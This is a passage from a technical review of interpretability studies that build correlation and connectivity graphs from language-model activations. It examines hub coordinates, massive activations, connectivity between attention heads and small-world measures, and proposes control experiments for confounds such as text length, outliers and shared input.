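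The results from early training suggest the opposite. Zheng and colleagues could already predict perplexity from the graph after eight training steps of Pythia-160M, when the model's average perplexity was about 43,000, compared with 21 at the end of training. They suggest that a model may first form an informative topology and then build its language ability on that. But a model with a perplexity of 43,000 has almost no language ability for the graph to reflect. It seems more likely that both the graph and the perplexity depended on which tokens were in the text. One could test this by using GPT-2's graphs to predict Pythia's perplexity on the same texts. If these predictions were nearly as good as those from Pythia's own graphs, the probe would mostly be measuring how difficult the text is.

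The same problem affects a second experiment, in which Zheng and colleagues trained probes to match a text's graph in one model with the same text's graph in another. The score is the chance that the correct match ranks above a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored 0.92 between GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, and 0.87 between Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the first version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues concluded that different models develop very similar topologies. However, the probes learn to translate between the two models, and they can succeed whenever both graphs help to identify the text. If text lengths were evenly spread, the probes could score 0.91 just by recovering each text's length to within about 35 tokens.

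The revised version presents matching as a way to detect whether one model descends from another. Copies of Pythia-160M scored above 0.96 even after 16,000 further training steps. But in the first version, Pythia-160M models that started from different random weights scored about 0.94, slightly above the 0.93 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2-0.5B. Models can therefore score high without shared ancestry. Liu and colleagues' fingerprint has no learned translation step, which may be why it found so little in common between independently trained models.

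### The same hubs in every text

Zheng and colleagues find hubs by adding up the absolute values of each coordinate's correlations with all the others. Of the 50 coordinates with the highest totals, nearly 40 are the same in every text. They call this set a "default network", after the brain's default mode network. (The main text gives the source of the texts as OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, but a caption gives it as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.) Two random sets of 50 from a layer of 896 coordinates, the width of Qwen2.5-0.5B, would share only about three, so chance can't explain the overlap. The model's fixed weights might explain it, as they might explain Liu and colleagues' recurring networks.

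The graph also varies with the subject of the text. Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-0.5B exam questions in ten subjects and averaged the graphs for each subject. Every pair of averages correlated above 0.9. Mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98 with one another and below 0.95 with law. A linear probe identified the subject from a question's graph about 9% better, on average, than from its activations. Some of this variation probably comes from vocabulary and notation, since a physics question contains more digits and symbols than a law question.

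They also searched for individual coordinates with a special role by fixing one at a time at values between −2 and 2. Coordinate 894 in layer 12, which they call a "STEM neuron", affected answers to science and engineering questions 3.57 times as much as answers to social science questions. A search over hundreds of coordinates will produce some large ratios by chance, so the result needs confirmation on new questions.

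### Switching off the hubs

In the revised version, Zheng and colleagues set the 1% of coordinates with the highest degree to zero in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy on MMLU fell by between 45.4% and 69.8%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates reduced it by less than 1%, and zeroing the most active coordinates reduced it by at least 20%. In the first version, zeroing high-degree coordinates in GPT-2 multiplied its perplexity by up to 263.

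Zheng and colleagues do not state whether the drops on MMLU are percentages of the original accuracy or percentage points, but a separate pruning experiment suggests the former. In that experiment, a drop of 11.73% left the 1.5-billion-parameter model with an accuracy of just over 51%. Its original accuracy must have been about 58% if the drop was relative, or 63% if it was in points. Losing at least 45.4 points from 63% would leave the model with an accuracy below 18%, which is lower than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

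The figures fit much better as relative losses. A model that falls to 25%, the score expected from guessing, loses 45.4% of its accuracy if it started at about 46%, and 69.8% if it started at about 83%. Published MMLU scores for the Qwen2.5 family run from the high forties for the smallest model to the mid-eighties for the largest, so the models without their hubs were probably doing little better than guessing.

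As with Liu and colleagues' masks, we can't tell from such a complete breakdown what the missing units do, and a random control covering only 1% of the coordinates will usually miss a vital one. The comparison with the most active coordinates is more informative because it helps determine whether the hubs are just coordinates with unusually large values.

### Extreme values on a few tokens

In many transformers, a few hidden-state coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in Llama 2 7B these values occur in two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first period or line break. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in many models, though not in Mistral-7B, any token in first position triggers them. They typically appear abruptly within a single layer, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found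 that their direction then stays stable through later layers.

The models that Zheng and colleagues studied are likely candidates. Li and Subramani found that very few patterns accounted for over 90% of the variation in activity in the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5. This coincided with unusually large values in some coordinates. The largest value in Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3.

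A simple calculation shows how extreme values could create hubs. Suppose that all coordinates vary independently from token to token, except that on the first token coordinate i sits aᵢ standard deviations away from its usual value. Over a text of t tokens, the correlation between coordinates i and j is approximately

rᵢⱼ = sᵢ sⱼ, where sᵢ = aᵢ / √(t + aᵢ²)

A coordinate's degree is then |sᵢ| times the sum of |sⱼ| over the other coordinates, so ranking coordinates by degree nearly amounts to ranking them by how extreme they are on the first token. If those first-token values barely depend on the text, the same hubs will appear for every text, even though no two coordinates in this example are related on the other tokens.

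Extreme values on the first token also worsen the problem of text length. If two coordinates are 20 standard deviations out on that token, they correlate at 0.61 in a text of 256 tokens and at 0.28 in a text of 1,024. A probe could estimate text length from the correlations between such pairs.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a related result about the table of hidden states, which has one row per token. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the total squared length of the others. The strongest single pattern in the table, measured by its largest singular value σ₁, satisfies

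σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. When M is far larger than R, one pattern accounts for nearly everything. In the middle layers of several models, including Pythia and Qwen2, they found that the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 and the table came close to containing a single pattern. Pearson correlation rescales every coordinate, so this doesn't guarantee that all coordinates correlate strongly. Those that share the spike will, and recomputing the graph without the first token would show how much of it depends on them.

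Extreme values could also explain the damage from ablation. Before each block, a transformer normalizes the hidden state, and many models do this by dividing each token's vector by its root mean square. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose hidden state has 1,536 coordinates, a single value of 8,000 raises the divisor above 200 and shrinks the token's other coordinates. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that transformers rely on outliers for this kind of rescaling. Many attention heads also direct most of their attention to the first token when they have little to contribute. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the extreme value from forming in Llama 3, this pattern disappeared. Zeroing such a coordinate therefore disturbs the whole model, even if it carried no information about the text.

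Replacing a coordinate's value with its average instead of zero tests whether a model depends on the information in that coordinate or only on its usual value. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) did this for the extreme values in a range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, using separate averages for first tokens and later ones. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

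| Model | Intact | Extreme values set to zero | Extreme values set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Llama 2 collapses without the extreme values but works just as well with constants in their place. Other models hardly need them. Owen and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5, and Zheng and colleagues set their hubs to zero without trying to replace the values with averages. The Qwen2.5 models may therefore have collapsed because they lost a constant.

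### Evidence that hubs are more than outliers

Zheng and colleagues found that removing the hubs did more damage than removing the most active coordinates, so the two sets are not the same. In two vision-language models, He and colleagues found the same difference, and the hubs recurred across inputs more consistently than the most active coordinates did. These results are the best evidence so far against the outlier explanation, although neither experiment was designed to test it. A measure that averages activity over a whole text could also miss an outlier, by ranking a coordinate with one extreme value below one that is moderately large throughout.

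GPT-2 provides further evidence that the loss of a few extreme values can't be the whole cause of the damage from ablating hubs. When Owen and colleagues zeroed the model's extreme values, its perplexity on Wikipedia text changed by less than 1%, whereas Zheng and colleagues' hub ablation multiplied perplexity by up to 263. Zeroing a coordinate on every token removes much more than its extreme values. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) found that a few coordinates with very high variance dominate the activity of GPT-2 and small Pythia models. After fine-tuning, a simple cutoff on just one of them could perform a classification task nearly as well as the full model. The hubs could be outliers of this kind.

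The most important MLP neurons aren't necessarily the most active. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026) estimated how much each neuron contributes to a model's predictions. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the top 1% by this measure overlapped only weakly with the top 1% by activity. Replacing the important neurons with their averages still severely damaged the model's predictions, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. These are different units from Zheng and colleagues' hubs, and they were selected by their effect on the model's loss rather than by correlation, so the result can't settle what those hubs are. But it does show that replacing units with their averages can reveal which ones are important.

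He and colleagues also tried to test the links themselves. They took a strongly correlated pair of coordinates and replaced the activity of one with that of its partner, which did little harm. Random values did moderate harm, and the partner's activity with its sign reversed did the most. He and colleagues take this to mean that the model depends on the relationship between the two. But two coordinates that spike in the same direction on the same token would give a similar result, because copying the partner keeps the spike and reversing the sign flips it.

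In another test, performance fell whether a few hubs were made stronger or weaker. In InternVL3-1B, changing a single coordinate was enough to cause the drop. This sensitivity would be consistent with a coordinate that sets the scale for all the others, but also with one that carries a finely tuned signal.

### The choice of axes

Rotating the axes of the hidden state can create links as well as remove them. If two uncorrelated coordinates, x and y, have variances of 9 and 1, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Each has a variance of (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and their covariance is (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so their correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. The graph now has a strong link between the two units, although together they carry the same information as before.

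This would make the search for hubs pointless if training did not favor some axes over others. Unlike plain gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, Adam, does favor some axes, because it divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradients.

*S2D* (2026) summarizes evidence that models trained with Adam develop an excess kurtosis above 100 in their activity, while models trained with plain gradient descent stay much lower. Excess kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a distribution, and it is zero for a bell curve. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before adjusting the weights. It nearly eliminates the outlier coordinates, and according to *S2D*, they disappear without any loss of performance.

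A transformer's coordinates are therefore not arbitrary, but they are special largely because of outliers. If the hubs Zheng and colleagues found are outliers, they stand out largely because of the training algorithm, and a model trained in another way could work without them. If the hubs aren't outliers, there is less reason to expect the important directions in the hidden state to line up with single coordinates.

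One useful experiment would be to rotate a trained model's hidden states before computing the correlations. If the probe predicts perplexity just as well, its success doesn't depend on these particular hubs. Another would be to look for hubs in a model trained with OrthoAdam.

### Links within a single layer

Each graph covers one layer. The coordinates within a layer have no direct connections to one another, so common input from earlier blocks could account for their correlations. He and colleagues describe their graphs as a picture of co-activation, not a literal wiring diagram. The links do not represent attention heads or MLP blocks, where the model combines information.

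A high degree is therefore weak evidence of integration. It shows that a coordinate varies together with many others, as it would if they all carried copies of the same signal. A coordinate that combined many independent signals in equal parts would correlate only weakly with each, at 0.1 if there were 100 signals.

He and colleagues come closer to measuring integration when they correlate tokens instead of coordinates. On average, the hidden states of image tokens and text tokens become more similar in deeper layers, while image tokens become barely more similar to one another. The researchers consider this consistent with increasing integration of images and text, but call the measure descriptive. Outliers can also affect it, since two tokens that share the same few very large coordinates will correlate strongly even if they otherwise differ.

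Zheng and colleagues did not identify small-world structure or modularity in their graphs, and they leave open whether either exists. Without a division into communities, we cannot tell whether their hubs connect different groups of coordinates or belong to a single large group whose values rise and fall together.

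## Structural and functional connectivity between attention heads

Attention heads, unlike the coordinates within a single layer, can affect one another, because later heads read what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. Li and colleagues therefore built two networks over the same heads, a structural one from the weights and a functional one from activity, and compared them.

### Three routes from one head to another

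An attention head uses the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V to compute lists of numbers called queries, keys and values from the residual stream. It computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each earlier one. It then averages the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys better match the query. The matrix W_O converts this average into the stream's format, and the head adds the result to the stream.

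An earlier head A can thus affect a later head B in three ways. By changing B's queries or keys, it changes which tokens B attends to. By changing B's values, it changes what B passes on. Li and colleagues measure the three routes as

SC_Q = ‖(W_V W_O)_A (W_Q W_Kᵀ)_B‖

SC_K = ‖(W_V W_O)_A (W_K W_Qᵀ)_B‖

SC_V = ‖(W_V W_O)_A (W_V W_O)_B‖

and add them up. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. If A wrote along a single direction of the stream and B read along a single direction, the norm would be the strength of A's writing times the strength of B's reading times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, ignoring its sign.

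The three routes come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021), which also shows how induction heads use the key route. An induction head continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. For example, after "Clarissa Dalloway" has appeared once, it makes "Dalloway" more likely to follow a second "Clarissa". To find the right place to copy from, it relies on an earlier head that adds information about each token to the token after it.

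Elhage and colleagues divided each norm by the norms of the two matrices and subtracted the amount expected from random matrices. Li and colleagues did neither, so a head with large weights appears strongly connected to every later head. In one of their comparisons, the largest structural link in trained GPT-2 Small is about 100,000 times as large as the largest in a copy with random weights. Each link multiplies four tables of weights, so making every table about 18 times larger would produce this gap (18⁴ is about 105,000), even if training did nothing to align the heads.

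Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removed the effect of size by using

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix through which one component writes and R the matrix through which another reads. If the two are oriented at random in a stream of d numbers, C² averages exactly 1/d, which puts C at about 0.036 for GPT-2 Small. In untrained models, only 2 to 3% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance on either side. In trained GPT-2 Small, 55% of pairs were above that range on the key route and 34% were below it. On the value route, 25% were above and 65% below. Training therefore does align heads with one another, but it also turns many of them away from directions that later heads read. In two Pythia models, the alignment appeared within the first thousand training steps and the avoidance only after that.

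Even a normalized score combines all directions into one number. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that some heads in GPT-2 communicate through subspaces of only one or two dimensions, and a norm over the whole matrix could easily understate these connections. Li and colleagues also caution that a strong structural link doesn't show that the model uses it on any particular text.

### Correlation through a shared input

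Rotating the stream's axes changes neither the structural norms nor the lengths of the heads' outputs, which Li and colleagues correlate to build the functional network. Their study therefore avoids the arbitrary choice of axes that affects graphs of hidden-state coordinates, but not the common-input confound. Suppose that each head's signal is

xᵢ = s + eᵢ

where s is a shared input with a variance of 1 and eᵢ is a private part with a variance of 0.25, independent of s and of the other heads' private parts. Any two signals have a covariance of 1 and a variance of 1.25 each, so they correlate at 1/1.25 = 0.8 even though neither head affects the other. After subtracting s from both, only the private parts remain, and the correlation is 0.

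*Measuring directed functional connectivity using non-parametric directionality analysis* describes the same problem in brain recordings, where researchers can remove a shared signal they have recorded, but there may always be another they haven't. In a language model, researchers can record everything, but they still have to choose what to subtract, and a rough approximation of s isn't enough. If it captures a fraction q of the variance of s, the remaining correlation is (1 − q) / (1 − q + 0.25), which is 0.67 when q is 0.5 and 0.29 when q is 0.9.

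Li and colleagues' main measure, which they call partial correlation, removes the effect of one number per token, the norm (length) of the residual stream vector. They use the uncorrected correlation as a simpler alternative. But each head reads 768 numbers per token from the stream in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so two heads that respond to the same kind of word can share much of this input even if the norm barely changes. The norm is also an odd choice because normalization removes differences in it before the heads read the stream. Correcting for the norm can help only to the extent that it correlates with something the heads respond to, such as whether a token comes first in the text.

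It's also unclear which stream's length they use. They describe the shared input as everything that earlier layers have written, but their formula has a superscript zero, which normally refers to the stream before the first layer. In that case, the correction would remove only the size of the initial token representation, not anything that heads or MLP blocks added later. If they use a later stream instead, part of its length may come from head A, and subtracting it could remove some of A's real influence on head B.

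Strong correlations within layers remain after the correction in both GPT-2 and Pythia, and Li and colleagues attribute them to the shared stream. They list as a limitation that their functional links can't separate direct interaction from shared upstream influence. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, makes the same point about clusters of heads, which may be active together because of a common driver and contribute little to the output.

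Neuroscientists often use "partial correlation" to mean a much stricter correction that removes the effect of every other region. In *An Efficient and Reliable Statistical Method for Estimating Functional Connectivity*, which averaged data from 515 people, ordinary correlations among 232 regions ranged from −0.45 to 0.83, while partial correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.18. *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates* notes that earlier studies found partial correlation much less reliable than ordinary correlation. This should be less of a problem for GPT-2, with 100,000 tokens and 144 heads, than for a short brain scan.

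Li and colleagues compare their correction to global signal regression, which subtracts the whole brain's average signal from every region. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about this method. *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* describes two 2009 papers that gave opposite advice on whether to use it. Once the average is removed, the remaining signals add up to zero at every moment, so some correlations must be negative whatever the brain is doing. The average may also contain real information about how regions interact, as *Attractor dynamics of a whole-cortex network model* argues from mouse data.

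Li and colleagues set negative correlations to zero because of this artifact. But the length of the stream isn't the average of the heads' signals, and removing it doesn't force any correlation below zero. Some of the negative links they discarded may therefore have been informative, for example about heads that are active on different kinds of token.

### No resting state

The resting-state scan that Li and colleagues imitate records spontaneous activity, which *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) defines as ongoing activity without any explicit external stimulation. A language model has no equivalent, because without a text there is no activity to record. Its weights and the text determine every activation, so running the same text again gives the same values, apart from rounding.

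All the covariation in a functional network of heads therefore comes from differences between tokens and their contexts. Even the private part eᵢ in the example above would have to be a response to the text, though one that other heads don't share. This also limits how far one can correct for common input. The complete stream at the current and earlier tokens fully determines a head's output, so removing the effect of all that input would leave nothing to correlate.

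The choice of text can create links or remove them. Suppose two heads both produce larger outputs on computer code than on prose, by D standard deviations, and are otherwise unrelated. If a share p of the tokens is code, their correlation is

r = p(1 − p)D² / (1 + p(1 − p)D²)

With D = 2, the correlation in the same model is 0.5 when half the text is code, 0.26 when a tenth is code, and 0 when there is none. Li and colleagues took their text from the Pile, a collection of many kinds of writing, which is a reasonable way to average over typical uses. Their measurement is more like a brain scan of someone reading an anthology than a scan of someone at rest.

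Researchers could add random noise to one head's output and record which later heads change. Because this variation doesn't come from the text, it would measure the head's influence directly. Li and colleagues leave causal measures of this kind to future work.

### Heads that share weights

Li and colleagues' first validation uses a known feature of Llama-3.1-8B, the grouping of its attention heads. Each of the model's 32 layers has 32 heads in eight groups of four. Each head has its own W_Q and W_O, but the heads in a group share W_K and W_V. Before collecting any data from the model, Li and colleagues predicted that heads in a group would have similar structural links, correlate more strongly, and tend to fall into the same community. They tested each prediction against 10,000 random reassignments of heads to groups, and all three held.

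The structural result is almost automatic because heads in the same group share weights. The incoming links of two such heads had cosine similarities of 0.997 on the key route and 0.995 on the value route. Li and colleagues consider the query route more informative, where the similarity was 0.981 within groups and 0.958 between them. But the formula for that route also includes the shared W_K, so some similarity was guaranteed there too.

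Functional correlations averaged 0.360 in absolute value between heads in the same group and 0.176 between heads in different groups of the same layer. This difference was less predictable, because the four heads in a group can attend to different tokens and process what they find in different ways. Heads in a group correlate more because they share keys and values, so the functional network can detect a real feature of the architecture, in this case common input. Neither figure reflects interaction, because heads in one layer run in parallel and can't affect one another.

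For the third prediction, Li and colleagues ran the Louvain algorithm on the functional network and measured purity, the average share of a group's heads that fall into the same community. Purity was 0.795, compared with 0.685 when they shuffled the heads within each layer. The difference is about 16 standard deviations of the shuffled results, so chance can't explain it. But it isn't large, since an average of 3.2 of a group's four heads ended up together, compared with 2.7 after shuffling.

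### A known circuit in GPT-2

The second validation uses a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the letter to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. They replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from other sentences and measured the effect on the answer. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven classes.

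| Class | What the heads do | Number | Layers (0–11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Detect that a name has occurred before | 3 | 0–3 |
| Previous token | Copy information from one token to the next | 2 | 2–4 |
| Induction | Detect the repeated name by another route | 4 | 5–6 |
| S-inhibition | Steer later heads away from the repeated name | 4 | 7–8 |
| Name mover | Copy the remaining name to the output | 3 | 9–10 |
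| Backup name mover | Take over if the name movers are off | 8 | 9–11 |
| Negative name mover | Push against the name that the name movers copy | 2 | 10–11 |

Li and colleagues computed communities from general text, without using these sentences, and asked how well the communities match the classes. Purity is now the share of the 26 heads that belong to the community containing most of their class. It has an obvious weakness, since putting every head into a single community would score a perfect 1. Normalized mutual information (NMI) avoids this by measuring how much a head's community reveals about its class:

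NMI = 2 I(C; Y) / (H(C) + H(Y))

I is the information shared by the communities C and the classes Y, and H is the entropy of each, which measures how varied the labels are. NMI is 0 when the communities and classes are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

They compared the results with two baselines. For the first, they kept the communities and shuffled the class labels among the 26 heads. For the second, they repeated the whole analysis on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The last row of the table shows a third baseline, which they did not use. It ignores activity and groups the heads by their published positions into layers 0–3, 4–7 and 8–11.

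| Grouping of the 26 heads | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Communities from uncorrected correlation | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Communities from partial correlation | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Shuffled class labels (average) | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |
| Random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Three equal bands of layers | 0.57 | 0.88 |

Both sets of communities match the classes better than shuffled labels do, with p-values between 0.0003 and 0.006. The comparison with random weights overstates how good this match is. The random model's NMI of 0.05 is well below what shuffled labels give, probably because that model has hardly any communities to match (its modularity is 0.008, against 0.176 for the trained model).

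The comparison with a random-weight copy shows that the match depends on training, but it doesn't identify what training contributed. In an untrained model, attention is spread almost evenly over earlier tokens, so all the heads average roughly the same input and their outputs probably grow and shrink together. Almost any specialization among the heads would break this shared variation up into communities.

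Depth is a more serious problem. Each class occupies a narrow range of layers, and three equal bands of layers match the classes better than either set of communities does. The strong correlations within layers suggest that the communities partly follow depth. If so, they would match the classes to some extent even if activity revealed nothing else about what the heads do. Shuffling labels among all 26 heads can't rule this out, because it destroys the relationship with depth. Swapping labels only between heads in the same or neighboring layers would be a better test.

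The test also gives a higher score when classes are separated, but a circuit works because heads of different classes pass information to one another. A method that found the whole circuit and put all 26 heads into one community would have an NMI of 0. A high NMI therefore indicates that heads with similar roles are active on similar tokens, which helps classify heads but is weak evidence about which ones interact.

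The communities that Wang found from the weights of GPT-2 Small each span at least eight of the model's 12 layers. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's induction heads (identified by their behavior) and two of its three name mover heads. Fixing all 30 heads at their average output reduced the model's ability to copy repeated sequences by 94.7%, compared with 1.9% for random sets of heads from the same layers. Fixing only the five induction heads reduced it by 60.8%.

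Li and colleagues acknowledge that they recovered known structure and did not discover any new circuit.

### Two models with the same shape

The third validation compares GPT-2 Small with Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers, heads and stream coordinates but differs in training data, training procedure and position encoding. Their structural and functional matrices look very different. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks reflect what each model learned as well as its architecture, and suggest using them as fingerprints, as Liu and colleagues did with functional networks.

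This comparison has no null model. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two matrices would look different even if the same training recipe had produced both models. Comparing several Pythia models trained from different random weights would show how much variation to expect.

The input may also have differed unintentionally. Li and colleagues used the same text sample for both models, split into tokens for GPT-2. Pythia numbers its tokens differently, so if they reused GPT-2's token numbers instead of the text, Pythia's input was gibberish.

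### How closely activity follows the weights

Li and colleagues measure structure-function coupling as the Pearson correlation between structural and functional strength across all pairs of heads in different layers. They also calculate it separately for the early, middle and late thirds of each model.

| Model | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.075 | 0.173 | 0.104 | 0.011 |
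| GPT-2 Small | −0.03 | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.00 | 0.40 | – | −0.07 |

Over all layers, the weights account for only about 0.6% of the variation in which heads are active together (a correlation of 0.075). Even the highest correlation, 0.40 in Pythia's early layers, accounts for 16%.

A model can have positive coupling within each third of its layers but none overall, because the overall figure also includes pairs of heads in distant layers. In Wang's map, the first layer of GPT-2 is strongly aligned with the last two, and the share of linked pairs roughly doubles with distance. If functional correlations are weaker between distant layers, these pairs would lower the overall figure.

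Coupling is usually stronger in the brain, where *Beyond tractography in brain connectivity mapping with dMRI morphometry and functional networks* gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.6. The closest equivalent to Li and colleagues' measure comes from the healthy control group in *Alterations of functional and structural connectivity in patients with brain metastases*. Among physically connected pairs of regions, structural and functional strength correlated at 0.32 or 0.35, depending on how finely the researchers divided the brain.

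Higher figures often come from models that use more information. Vázquez-Rodríguez, Suárez and colleagues (2019), in *Gradients of structure–function tethering across neocortex*, predicted each brain region's functional links from physical distance and two measures of indirect connection. Their model explained 30% of the variation on average, ranging from 4% to 62% across regions. Distance was the best single predictor. Neighboring regions tend to be both wired together and active together, but attention heads have no position in space that could produce the same effect.

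Coupling is also likely to be weak even between heads that do interact. Two of the three structural routes change where a head attends, which needn't make its output longer, so one head could completely redirect another without any correlation between the lengths of their outputs. The structural network is also directed, while the functional one is not. Benozzo, Baron and colleagues (2024), in *Macroscale coupling between structural and effective connectivity in the mouse brain*, consider this mismatch a limitation of brain studies too. Finally, Li and colleagues leave out the MLP blocks, which they name as a limitation, so the structural network omits any influence that passes from one head to another through an MLP neuron.

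In the brain, Vázquez-Rodríguez and colleagues found close coupling in sensory and motor areas and much looser coupling in areas that combine many kinds of information. Llama and Pythia similarly have their strongest coupling in the early layers, nearest the input. GPT-2 is an exception, with coupling still at 0.20 in the late layers, and three models are too few to establish a general pattern.

Wang found a clearer relationship between weights and activity among MLP neurons. Each neuron reads along one direction and writes along another, so C is the absolute cosine between one neuron's writing direction and another's reading direction. In GPT-2 Small, 140,927 pairs have a cosine of at least 0.2, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. These are the most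 strongly linked of about 620 million pairs, so coupling across the whole network could still be very weak.

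## Small-world structure and reasoning performance

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, also built a functional network of attention heads, but they studied its overall shape rather than structure–function coupling, which describes pairs of heads. They report that models do better on reasoning puzzles when this network is closer to a small world, with high clustering and short paths. *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?* (2026) also tests for small-world structure, but in graphs of the hidden states that a model produces for a single text. The idea of linking small-world structure to reasoning performance comes from research on human intelligence, where the evidence has since become weaker.

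### Small-world brains and intelligence

Huang and colleagues draw on work by Nicolas Langer and colleagues, who in 2012 linked higher scores on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, to higher clustering and shorter paths in functional brain networks. *Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence* had earlier found that, in a group of 79 people, the more intelligent had anatomical brain networks with higher global efficiency. Global efficiency is the average of 1/d over all pairs of nodes, where d is the number of steps on the shortest path between the two nodes. A pair with no path counts as zero.

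Larger studies of functional networks have mostly found no such link. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* (Metzen, Stammen and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a study of 19 people. Later studies of 29, 54 and 1,096 people found no relationship between intelligence and global efficiency. Metzen and colleagues analyzed four datasets totaling more than 2,000 people. Neither global efficiency nor small-world propensity, a relative of the small-world index, was related to intelligence in any of the datasets, though clustering was related to it in two.

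*Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* (Petrova, 2026) describes an even larger analysis of 5,937 children and 847 adults by Fiona Molloy, Chandra Sripada and colleagues. None of their nine whole-brain measures, including small-worldness, meaningfully predicted cognitive ability. Measures of individual regions did, especially how strongly a region connects to its own community. Stronger connections went with higher ability in some regions and lower ability in others.

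Whether intelligence depends on a small-world architecture is still an open question. *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026) concludes from data on 831 adults that it does. Those adults come from the Human Connectome Project, which also supplied data for both negative studies, so the disagreement probably comes from the methods. The 2026 study modeled anatomy and activity together.

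Anatomical networks give the idea more support, but brain size complicates the evidence. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) found higher clustering and efficiency in people with higher cognitive scores, in a sample of 38,824. The most consistent results came from networks weighted by the number of reconstructed fiber paths between regions, and that number correlated at 0.80 with brain volume. When the researchers corrected for the volume of each region, the average association between a region's connections and cognitive ability fell from 0.10 to 0.03. They think the extra wiring of a larger brain may be part of the explanation, but a network measure that depends so heavily on size is weak evidence about organization.

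### A graph from 400 puzzles

Huang and colleagues used DRE-Bench, a set of abstract puzzles in which the model has to work out a hidden rule. They took 200 puzzles about the attributes of objects (Level 1) and 200 about spatial relationships (Level 2). As the model wrote its answer, they recorded every head's query vector at each token. They then averaged these vectors over the answer to get one vector per head for each puzzle.

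Pearson's coefficient can't compare lists, so they used canonical correlation analysis. It looks for a weighted mix of the numbers in one head's query and a mix of the numbers in another's that correlate as strongly as possible over the puzzles. It then looks for a second pair of mixes, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Before this step, Huang and colleagues reduced each head's queries to the directions that contain 99% of their variance. The similarity of heads i and j is

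Sᵢⱼ = atanh(ρ₁) + atanh(ρ₂) + … + atanh(ρᵣ)

where the ρ's are the canonical correlations and r is the number of directions kept for whichever head has fewer. The function atanh gives extra weight to strong correlations, turning 0.5 into 0.55 and 0.99 into 2.65.

They kept the most similar 25% of pairs as links and computed

SWI = (C / C_rand) × (E / E_rand)

where C is the average clustering, E is the global efficiency, and the values marked "rand" come from degree-preserving random graphs.

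This measure uses the direction of a head's activity as well as its size, whereas Li and colleagues correlated the lengths of head outputs. Like those lengths, it doesn't change when the axes are rotated. But it is highly vulnerable to the common-input confound. In a Llama model, a query is a fixed linear function of the normalized residual stream, apart from the position encoding. All the heads in a layer receive the same stream, which changes gradually from one layer to the next, so heads at similar depths are likely to look similar even if they attend to different things.

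Chance can also produce high similarity. If two unrelated heads each kept 100 directions, the strongest canonical correlation between them over 400 puzzles would be about 0.87. Over the 200 puzzles of a single level, at least one correlation would be exactly 1, because centering 200 readings leaves only 199 dimensions, and two sets of 100 directions must then overlap. Huang and colleagues don't report how many directions the heads kept. They note that the sum depends on this number, so a head whose queries vary in many ways can score highly with many others regardless of what it responds to.

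The graphs also depend on the text each model wrote. A weak model may produce a rambling or repetitive answer, so its network could differ from a strong model's because the text differs. Having every model read the same correct answers would remove the difference in text.

### The association with performance

Huang and colleagues measured performance by the average loss per token on the correct answer, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. The table shows results for all six models they compared and four of the seven training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B.

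| Model | Level 1 loss | Level 1 index | Level 2 loss | Level 2 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.082 | 1.82 | 0.241 | 1.70 |
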